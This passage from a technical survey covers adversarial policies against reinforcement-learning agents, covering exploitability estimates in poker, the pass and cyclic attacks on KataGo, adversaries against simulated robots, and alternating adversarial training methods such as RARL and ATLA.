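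In limit hold'em, they also compared the learned adversary with *local best response*, a heuristic built for poker. The figures below are NashConv, summed over both seats, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

| Agent | Exact value | Learned adversary | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
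| Acts at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

In the 2020 preprint, the learned adversary achieved only 69% of the exact exploitability of the player who always calls, while the heuristic achieved 99%. The exact exploitability is the same in both versions, so the learned adversary's rise to 97% in the later version comes entirely from better training of the adversary. A tester who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated by almost a third how much an opponent can win from this player.

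Researchers have rarely done this kind of check in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers and the games in which each reported exact exploitability. The largest of these games has 24,576 information states (situations that a player can tell apart), and the most common, Leduc poker, has 936. In 2025, they released exact calculations for five games that each have between 6 million and 27 million information states.

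They used these calculations to compare training methods, but they report no direct test of a learned adversary against the exact values. They checked that their version of one training method gave about the same approximate exploitability as originally reported: 0.14 against 0.15 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and 0.20 both times in a version of Dark Hex. This is good evidence that they implemented the method correctly, but both approximations could miss the same weakness. A direct test would now take little extra time, since the exact calculation takes less than two minutes once the adversary has finished training.

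### A heuristic built for poker

Local best response, which Timbers and colleagues credit to Lisý and Bowling, needs no training. Before each action, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hand the agent could hold. It then looks a short way ahead and estimates the value of each option with a hand-written heuristic. The usual heuristic values each option as if the players will only check or call for the rest of the hand.

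This assumption is exactly right against a player who always calls, which is why the heuristic slightly beats the learned adversary there, but it can be badly wrong against other players. In no-limit hold'em, the learned adversary won 47.9 big blinds a hand from a player who calls or raises with equal probability, while the best published result for the heuristic was 24.4.

The order was reversed against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program. The learned adversary could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all-in, and it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The heuristic's results depended on which actions its users let it take:

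| Actions allowed to the heuristic | Check or call only in the first two rounds | Won per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | no | 522 |
| 56 bet sizes | no | 763 |
| 56 bet sizes | yes | 3,763 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | yes | 4,020 |

With 56 bet sizes, the heuristic won about five times as much when its users stopped it from betting in the early rounds. A true best response could never gain from this restriction, because it could already choose to check and call in those rounds. The heuristic's early bets must therefore have been mistakes, probably because its rule ignores all later betting.

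In the best of these results, Slumbot loses more than five times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. This suggests that the learned adversary missed at least two thirds of what it could have won. The comparison isn't exact, because Timbers and colleagues played against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, while the heuristic played against the original. Still, their adversary had recovered over 90% of the exact value in most of its tests against simpler players, and those tests didn't indicate a gap this large. A tester can guard against such gaps by running several kinds of adversary and keeping the highest result.

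### AlphaZero in chess and Go

The exact worst case isn't known for chess or Go, so testers have to guess how far an adversary falls short of it from how much the result improves when they use a better adversary. The chess adversary in the 2020 preprint beat only an early version of AlphaZero, perhaps because it never found a first win against later versions to learn from. The published paper reports tests of AlphaZero only in Go.

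Timbers and colleagues compared two Go agents that had learned to evaluate positions differently. The first learned to predict the final result of the game, and the second learned to predict its own estimate 25 steps later. Both examined 800 continuations before each move. The first agent won only 23% of its games against the second, but the researchers judged it less exploitable because their adversary beat it in roughly 20% of games and beat the second agent in 40%.

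That ranking is weak evidence of which agent is more exploitable. If the adversary played both colors equally often, its win rates of 20% and 40% are average results of −0.6 and −0.2. A copy of either agent would average 0 against the original, so neither result is a useful bound on exploitability. Even two informative bounds would not settle the ranking, because the adversary may have come closer to the worst case for one agent than for the other.

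Timbers and colleagues then trained the adversary on a curriculum. It first played AlphaZero with one simulation, or visit, per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This raised the results to around 90%, which corresponds to an exploitability of at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. The agents hadn't changed, so training from scratch had missed 50 to 70 percentage points, far more than the 20-point difference behind the ranking. The chess adversary was trained without such a curriculum and might have beaten the later versions too if it had used one.

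According to the preprint, the Go adversary won through an end-of-game scoring error. This is a real weakness under the definition of exploitability, because the scoring rule is part of the game and an agent trained under that rule could have learned it. A skeptic could answer that the loss shows little about the agent's skill at Go, since two human players would agree on who had won. Critics raised the same objection to attacks on KataGo.

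Whether the loss should count depends on the purpose of the test. It should count if the agent will be deployed under those exact rules. But a tester who wants to know how well the agent understands Go should correct the scoring error, for instance with an extra rule, and train a new adversary. If the new adversary also wins, the scoring error was not the only problem. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, and it still lost to a new adversary.

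Each experiment in the published paper used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network. The adversary trained for 100,000 updates of 2,048 positions each, or about 205 million positions. The original AlphaZero schedule has 800,000 updates, so a laboratory with more computing power could train an adversary eight times as long and might find more weaknesses.

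### When the adversary loses

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack was more likely to succeed against a weak agent. If each training run has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular weakness, five independent runs will all miss it with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If the chance is three in five, that probability falls to about 1%. A tester who has seen five failures can't tell which of these cases applies, or whether any run of that length would ever find the weakness.

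Researchers can learn more by running the same attack, with the same budget, on an agent with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues found their simple poker players especially helpful while developing their adversary, because the exact values were mostly known. This test can expose a broken attack, but it gives less reassurance about a strong agent, whose weaknesses may be much harder to find than those of a player who always calls.

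The time an adversary takes to succeed also indicates how hard a policy is to exploit. In Leduc poker, a CFR+ policy stopped after seven iterations has nearly the same exact exploitability as a policy that always folds (1.01 and 1). But the adversary needed more training to exploit the CFR+ policy, so an opponent with few chances to practise might never learn to do it.

### Limits on the adversary

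The exact worst case allows the opponent any legal policy, while a tester usually has a smaller class $\mathcal M$ in mind or can only search within one. The agent's exploitability within that class is

$$\operatorname{expl}_{\mathcal M}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\mu \in \mathcal M} V(\pi,\mu) \;\le\; \operatorname{expl}(\pi).$$

An adversary with restricted actions gives only a lower bound on how much a worst-case opponent could win. In poker with free bet sizes, for example, this is true even of a perfect best response that may only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Restricting the adversary's information has the same effect, for example when it cannot remember earlier rounds. So does a limited training budget, because it excludes every policy that would take longer to find.

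A restricted class of opponents can be the right one to study. If outsiders can play only a few hundred games against a deployed agent, a weakness that takes 100 million games to find may matter little to the agent's owner, unless somebody else finds and publishes it. Timbers and colleagues similarly say that limited access might make worst-case play unrealistic and head-to-head results more relevant.

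Changing the agent's own settings creates a different agent. The same Go network plays a different policy with 800 simulations per move than with one, so a bound for the one-simulation agent does not apply to the 800-simulation agent. Measuring how much the extra search helps against a particular adversary requires a new test.

### What a report on an attack should state

Without the details below, readers can't judge how tight a bound is or what a failed attack is worth.

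| What to state | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget and stopping rule | A short run may end before the adversary finds anything | McAleer and colleagues: 1.5 million timesteps in the card game Goofspiel |
| Number of seeds, with the result of each | The best run hides how often the others failed | *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*: mean and 95% confidence interval over five seeds |
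| Starting point and any curriculum | Adversaries that start differently can get very different results | Timbers and colleagues: 20% to 40% of Go games from scratch, around 90% after a curriculum |
| Access to the agent | Seeing the agent's action probabilities makes planning easier | Timbers and colleagues: the search queries the agent's policy directly |
| The agent's search, in play and in the adversary's planning | The adversary may plan against a weaker version than it meets | Timbers and colleagues: 800 simulations in play, only the policy network in planning |
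| Actions open to the adversary | The bound may change several-fold | The heuristic against Slumbot: 763 or 3,763 with the same bet sizes |
| Final test games and their error | A small sample can create a weakness or hide one | Timbers and colleagues: 200,000 games for each result with the heuristic in limit hold'em |

The Goofspiel entry comes from *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a way to train a population, or stored set, of policies. To estimate exploitability in games too large to calculate it exactly, the researchers trained new adversaries from scratch against saved checkpoints, separately for each player. They list the algorithm, network size, learning rate and stopping rule.

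They also used the same settings for these test adversaries as for the ones that had helped to train the population. This keeps the comparison between training methods simple, but if these settings tend to miss some kind of weakness, it could survive training, and the test would probably miss it too. Adding an adversary with a different learning algorithm or a much larger budget would make the estimate more convincing.

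## What weaknesses have trained adversaries found in strong agents?

Most of the strong agents that lost to trained adversaries lost by making blunders that a much weaker player would avoid. The two best-documented cases are a set of simulated robots, which Gleave et al. (2020) attacked, and the Go program KataGo, which Wang et al. (2023) attacked. All of these agents had learned by self-play, and none had yet been trained to withstand such attacks. KataGo's developers began that training in December 2022, so the results below describe an older version.

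### A blocker that never stands up

The robots compete in a physics simulator. Each observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues had trained them in pairs, with each robot playing against randomly chosen older versions of its partner. The adversaries trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as these robots.

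In You Shall Not Pass, the agent is a humanoid runner that has to get past a humanoid blocker. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner stopped it in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. In the penalty shootout, the adversary also kept goal from the ground, and it beat most of the kickers more often than the normal goalkeepers did.

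Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the adversary caused these falls by "masking" the runner. They replaced its readings of the opponent's joints with fixed values typical of the start of a game, then ran both blockers against it again.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside the runner | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

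Hiding the opponent from the runner made the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but the masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. If the adversary had been winning by physically getting in the way, masking would have helped it, so it must have been winning through what the runner observed. More information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, who can ignore it, so the runner's network was handling this information badly.

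The adversary in this test had trained against the normal runner, so the 99% does not measure the masked runner's worst case. An adversary trained against the masked runner would probably do well just by standing in its way, since the runner can't see it. The normal blocker already beats the masked runner 78% of the time without such training.

### Weaker results in sumo

In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. One of the three agents fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. A rule change may also have helped the adversary. Bansal and colleagues had counted a fall before any contact as a tie, while Gleave and colleagues counted it as a win for the player still standing.

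The adversary did badly when four-legged "Ant" robots played the same game. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an Ant has fewer joints with which to influence what its opponent observes. Its joint positions amount to 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Image classifiers also seem easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. But a four-legged robot is harder to topple anyway, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

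### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19, or passing. Stones of the same color connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The game ends after two passes in a row. Each player then scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point they enclose, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

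Before counting, human Go players agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them if play continued, and remove them. A computer needs a fixed rule, such as the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which an empty region scores for a player only if it touches none of the other player's stones. KataGo's version first removes only the dead stones that could not survive even if the opponent passed on every turn.

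Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength from chains of match results and ratings. Without search, it plays at about the level of a weak professional. With more than about 128 visits per move, it is stronger than any human.

### The pass attack

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves nearly all the rest to KataGo. It also places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where a human would consider them dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores for its corner because the empty points there touch only its own stones. The empty points in KataGo's much larger area also touch the stray stones, so they score nothing.

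This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. But even with a perfect model of KataGo's search, the adversary won only 8% of games when KataGo used 16 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. It won the three games in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

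Some Go players objected that this attack only exploits a scoring convention. Two humans would agree that KataGo had won, and a human in KataGo's place might well have passed too. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on. Its network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained on this version at least as often as on any other. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo play more like a human. This shows that passing was a real mistake in these games, but it doesn't settle whether KataGo understands Go. The second attack answers the objection better because it also works under human rules.

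### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, while the patched KataGo remained about as strong as before, winning 46% of its games against the original. They trained a new adversary against the patched version. It learned to capture one enormous group, in four stages:

1. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead.
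2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started its small group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move at any time until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. In such games, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

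| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The patch can't have caused the weakness, since the adversary did equally well against the original. The last two figures have standard errors of five to six points. To finish those games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also ran many search threads in parallel, which makes a search with the same number of visits weaker. Still, 10 million visits is far more than anyone uses in normal play, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

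Training this adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and much of that went into gaining the last few percentage points of win rate. An earlier version, trained with 4.7% as much computing power as KataGo, already won 65% of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research, reports 94 wins in 100 games with 8% as much. The true percentages may be smaller, because the estimate of KataGo's training compute is a lower bound.

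Partway through training, after about 220 million steps, the adversary was exploiting another weakness by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

### How much does search help?

An expert on the team chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each marking its last chance to win. KataGo found a correct move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. More search helps, but the adversary can adapt to it. The fully trained adversary, which had practised against much deeper search, set traps that took more moves to close. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the fastest capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games.

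Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits instead. It chose a losing move in all five.

### Other programs, and humans without computers

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. These win rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat either program.

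Humans had much more success with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the online server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran with 100,000 visits each. Other players have repeated the attack, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the affected programs.

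So the adversary's 6% win rate against Leela Zero is a poor measure of how safe Leela Zero is. Leela Zero has the same weakness as KataGo, and an attacker who can adjust to how it plays can exploit it. Keeping a program private also offers limited protection, since an attacker can develop the strategy on a public program and then use it on the private one.

### Why do the attacks work?

Self-play covers a narrow range of positions, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would beat the agents. An opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout, where they played goalkeeper and won whenever the kicker missed.

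Wang and colleagues ran a similar check with simple hand-written opponents, and here strange play alone won many games. One opponent, which played random moves as close to the edge of the board as it could, won 45% of its games as White against unpatched KataGo without search. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to this opponent and to another that placed stones at random anywhere. But none of the hand-written opponents did well once KataGo had 4 visits, or against the patched version. Strange positions may largely explain the pass attack, but they can't explain the cyclic attack.

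The adversary's own network predicted the final scores of pass-attack games almost perfectly, with about one fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network needs per position, so the attack was not too hard for a neural network to evaluate. The adversary's network had trained on thousands of such games, and KataGo's probably had not.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of a robot's network over 20,000 timesteps against each opponent, and fitted a statistical model to the activations from matches against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations from matches against the adversary were the least likely. Those from matches against the random opponent were only slightly more likely, yet in most of the games the random opponent hardly ever won. In Sumo Humans, even unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent did. Unusual activations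 therefore accompany these defeats but are not enough to cause them.

Gleave and colleagues' explanation is that the adversary's training finds inputs that mislead the agent's network. Researchers had already found *adversarial examples* for image classifiers, which are images altered, often invisibly, so that the classifier mislabels them. An adversary in a game can't edit the agent's observations directly, but it can choose which pose the agent sees. This explanation fits the robot results well, because the adversary's particular pose made the runner fall, random movements did not, and masking the runner's view of the adversary removed the effect.

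The comparison with adversarial images fits the cyclic attack less well. An adversarial image usually depends on a precise pattern of pixels that a person couldn't produce by hand, but Pelrine carried out the cyclic attack in many different positions and against several programs. This suggests a general gap in what these programs have learned about Go.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that the ring itself is the problem. They broke the ring in existing positions by changing one or two stones, without changing the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently. Inside the network, a few channels in layer 26 changed a lot, while the layer before it changed little. The same channels differed between this KataGo network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. The fault may still start in an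 earlier layer and only become visible in layer 26.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, describes a likely cause in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An *eye* is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false, and so offers no lasting protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails when the group forms a loop, because stones that look cut off from each other may connect around the loop. Such groups are rare in self-play, so a network that relies on rules like this seldom loses a game because of them. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

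Another possible cause is the convolutional design of these networks, in which most layers pass information only between neighbouring points. Such a network might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. On a ring, the total could go round more than once, so that the network counts the same liberties again, which would explain why KataGo considers the ring safe. But convolution can't be the only cause, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the cyclic attack also beat a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

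### Beating KataGo, losing to beginners

The adversaries are poor Go players. A novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the pass-adversary easily. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. Its search treated human opponents as if they were KataGo. This handicapped it, but the team doubts that a better model of humans would have made much difference.

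The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a single rating for each player cannot describe them. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits is more than 600 points above the top human. Based on its results against KataGo alone, the adversary would therefore be rated at least 1,200 points above the top human.

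Self-play does not protect even an agent as strong as KataGo from an opponent that has trained to win in one particular way. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make self-play a fairly safe method at KataGo's level. Their argument may still hold among players who are all trying to play well.

Similar reversals occur between versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, the pass-adversary was winning only about 22% of its games against the older network that lost every game to random moves. The cyclic adversary does badly against the first network in its curriculum. The team's expert suspects that this network makes so many unnecessary defensive moves that some save the threatened group by accident.

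The robot results are also not transitive, even though the game seems like one that should have a clear order of skill. The runner that can see its opponent does better than the masked runner against the normal blocker, but far worse against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues therefore urge caution with self-play and other methods that assume transitivity, since an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent may be getting worse against opponents it hasn't yet played.

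## How do agent and adversary train in turn?

*Alternating training* freezes one player while the other learns, then switches them, and repeats this many times. The adversary learns to exploit a weakness in the agent, and the agent then practises against that adversary. Practice changes the agent, so the old adversary may no longer be its worst-case opponent, and the next round trains a new one.

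In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL, the version that much later work builds on. They wanted robots trained in a simulator to keep working when real conditions differ from the simulated ones, such as when the floor is more slippery. Nobody can list every such difference, but many act like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. So they trained an adversary to apply whatever forces hurt the robot's performance most.

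This adversary pushes on fixed points of the robot's body, such as the feet, up to a maximum force. It has no body and does not play a game of its own, unlike a Go player or a sumo wrestler. The set-up is still a zero-sum Markov game, because two policies act at every step and their rewards are exact opposites.

### The algorithm, line by line

Let $\theta$ be the agent's parameters and $\phi$ the adversary's. RARL looks for the policies that attain

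$$\max_\theta \min_\phi V(\pi_\theta, \mu_\phi).$$

1. Give both networks random parameters, $\theta_0$ and $\phi_0$.
2. Begin round $i$ with the agent's parameters from the previous round.
3. Freeze the adversary at $\phi_{i-1}$ and update the agent $N_\pi$ times. For each update, play a new batch of episodes and keep the states, the agent's actions and its rewards $r_t$. A policy-gradient method then changes $\theta$ to increase the agent's return.
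4. Freeze the agent at its new parameters $\theta_i$ and update the adversary $N_\mu$ times, starting from $\phi_{i-1}$. Each update again needs a new batch of episodes, but this time the algorithm keeps the adversary's actions and the rewards $-r_t$.
5. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over, then return both policies.

Step 4 is the same one-player problem as attacking a frozen agent, and step 3 reverses the roles by training the agent against a frozen adversary. In the first round, the adversary's parameters are random, so its pushes are badly aimed. The adversary trains last, so the algorithm returns one that has trained against the final agent. Its performance is only a rough check on that agent, because the last phase may be short. The loop doesn't test whether the policies have settled.

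Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that, like PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained for 100 rounds on the easiest task and 500 on the others. They don't report $N_\pi$ or $N_\mu$, although both turn out to matter.

### Robots under pressure

The tests used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task, each from a different random seed, and compared them with policies that TRPO had trained without an adversary. The table gives the average reward of the best policy when nothing pushes on the robot.

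| Task | Where the adversary pushed in training | Trained without an adversary | Trained with RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer (a three-part swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (a one-legged jumper) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

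RARL's best policy gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and lost about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 seeds, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. So training against an adversary did not reduce ordinary performance much on these tasks, and it seems to have improved some runs that would otherwise have gone badly.

To test robustness more directly, Pinto and colleagues froze the finished agents and trained an adversary to push on them. The RARL agents kept more of their reward than the others. They also performed better when the robot's mass or the friction differed from the training values.

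The adversary's pushes were sensible. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up or drop the pole. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, since the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

The comparison agents had never encountered any disturbance, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the gain requires a learned adversary and how much would come from random pushes. The test adversary could apply the same kind of forces as the training adversary, so the tests measured exploitability within a narrow class of opponents, not robustness to everything that could go wrong with a robot. All of the tests took place in the simulator, although the aim was to prepare robots for the real world.

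### An adversary that falsifies the sensors

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an adversary that changes the robot's sensor readings but not the robot itself. At every step, the adversary sees the true state $s$ and replaces it with a false reading $\hat s$, in which each number must stay within a small limit of its true value. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the robot moves from its true state $s$.

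If the agent is frozen, false readings are the adversary's actions in an ordinary Markov decision process, with transitions

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The agent's task is harder than in RARL because the agent never sees the true state, even when the adversary is frozen. Its best policy may therefore need to remember earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with a goal and traps, where the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The policy that would be optimal without the adversary repeatedly walked into a trap, while a policy with eight internal memory states reached the goal almost every time. Neither policy used a neural network, so the first policy's weakness came from the policy itself.

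Zhang and colleagues' method, ATLA, has the same two inner loops as RARL. It trains both players with PPO and updates each once per round. The best version of the agent has an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. To test each agent, they trained 100 to 200 new adversaries against it, tried five other kinds of attack, and recorded the lowest average reward. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

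| Task | LSTM, no adversary | LSTM, ATLA | Smoothness penalty, no memory | LSTM, ATLA and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 784 | 1,224 | 1,076 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,259 | 3,219 | 2,908 | 3,239 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | −513 | 716 | 2,511 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −886 | 2,485 | 3,028 | 4,806 |

The smoothness penalty discourages the network from changing its action much when a reading changes slightly. It works without an adversary in training, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it protected the agent better than ATLA did. Combining the penalty with ATLA worked best on all four tasks. This suggests that agents fail under false readings for two separate reasons, oversensitive networks and policies that leave no room for error, and that alternating training mainly helps with the second.

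The test is among the more thorough in this literature, but on three of the tasks the ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps, while the agents without an adversary trained for 2 million. Zhang and colleagues say that longer training does not help ordinary agents under strong attacks.

They also used one of the older attacks on versions of the best agents saved during training. On Walker2d, the reward under attack was 1,744 after 40% of training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. On Hopper, it reached 3,181 after 80% and fell to 2,244 by the end. The averages are noisy, but the last version may not be the most robust, which is a good reason to save and test intermediate ones.

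### Updating together or in turn

Both players could also update after every batch of games. This takes half as many games, because both learn from the same batch. But each player adjusts to an opponent that has changed by the next batch. When they take turns, the player that updates second responds to the other's latest version. In some simple games, simultaneous updates spiral away from the equilibrium, while alternating updates circle it without converging.

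Turns can also be too long. Pinto and colleagues warn that an agent can overfit to an adversary that stays fixed. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors agent from earlier trained against its worst-case opponent, which always plays paper, until it stopped improving. The agent would then play only scissors, and its exploitability would rise from 0.3 to 1.

### How many updates for each player?

The agent is supposed to improve its worst-case result, $\min_\phi V(\pi_\theta,\mu_\phi)$. If the adversary trains too little, the agent improves against an opponent far from the worst case. Training the adversary to convergence before every agent update would avoid this, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. Most methods instead update the adversary only a few times, or just once, before each agent update.

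Zhang and colleagues used one-to-one updates in all experiments and did not try other ratios, but they tuned the adversary's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. For the LSTM agents with ATLA alone, the adversary's policy had ten times the agent's learning rate on Hopper, three times on HalfCheetah, the same on Ant and about a third on Walker2d. So there were large differences in how fast the players learned despite the one-to-one updates, and the best balance seems to depend on the task.

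Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020, in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, that two players approach an equilibrium if each follows its own policy gradient and one learns much more slowly than the other. If the agent is the slow player, the adversary has time to stay close to a best response. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, policies stored as tables, some forced exploration, and a chance at every step that the game ends.

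The guarantee covers the slow player's exploitability averaged over all of training. At least one of the player's policies must therefore be nearly optimal, but the last one may not be. RARL and ATLA use neural networks, which break the theorem's assumption about tables, so the theorem gives a reason to favour a fast adversary in these methods but doesn't guarantee that training will work.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, take a different approach. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a policy first and the other responds, which is also what happens when a developer releases an agent and an attacker studies it. Their agent predicts how the adversary will respond to a change and includes this in its update. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the adversary's best response, the agent follows

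$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi}.$$

An ordinary policy gradient has only the first term. Suppose the agent chooses a number $x$, the adversary chooses $y$, and the agent's return is $xy + y^2/2$. The adversary's best response is $y = -x$, which leaves the agent with $-x^2/2$, so the agent should choose $x = 0$. If the agent is at $x = 1$ and the adversary is at $y = 0$, the ordinary gradient is $y = 0$, so the agent does not move. The second term is $(-1)(x+y) = -1$, which moves the agent toward $x = 0$.

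If the adversary had already trained to its best response, $y = -1$, the ordinary gradient would also be −1 and the second term would vanish. So in a zero-sum game, the correction replaces adversary training that has not happened yet. It takes a lot of computation because it uses a matrix of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of the adversary's parameters. A network like the one Pinto and colleagues used for HalfCheetah has about 5,700 parameters, so the matrix would have over 32 million entries.

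Huang and colleagues compared three schedules in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game where the adversary delays the agent's commands by up to ten steps. One alternated agent and adversary updates one-to-one, another gave the adversary three updates for each of the agent's, and the third used the Stackelberg update. The Stackelberg agents trained most steadily and varied least between the five seeds. However, the adversary's objective was not the exact opposite of the agent's, so the Stackelberg correction had a larger effect than it would in a zero-sum game.

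### Fresh or continued adversaries

RARL and ATLA resume training each adversary from where it stopped in the previous round. Training a new one every round would be far too slow. The robot adversaries in Gleave's experiments needed 20 million timesteps each, so 500 rounds of training from scratch would take 10 billion timesteps.

An adversary that continues training from one round to the next keeps up with small changes in the agent, but it tends to keep its style of attack. If it has learned to push the robot forwards, it may never try pushing backwards, even if the agent has become easy to push that way. Old weaknesses can also return unnoticed once the adversary has switched to other attacks. One compromise is to start a new adversary occasionally, and another is to store old adversaries and train the agent against all of them.

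A fresh adversary is easier to afford for the final test, which happens only once.

### When the adversary is too strong

Pinto and colleagues describe the adversary's maximum force in RARL as the setting that determines how bad the agent's training cases are, and they warn that very large forces make learning unstable. If the adversary has no force, RARL becomes ordinary training. An adversary with unlimited force can always stop the robot, so the agent gets the same bad result whatever it does.

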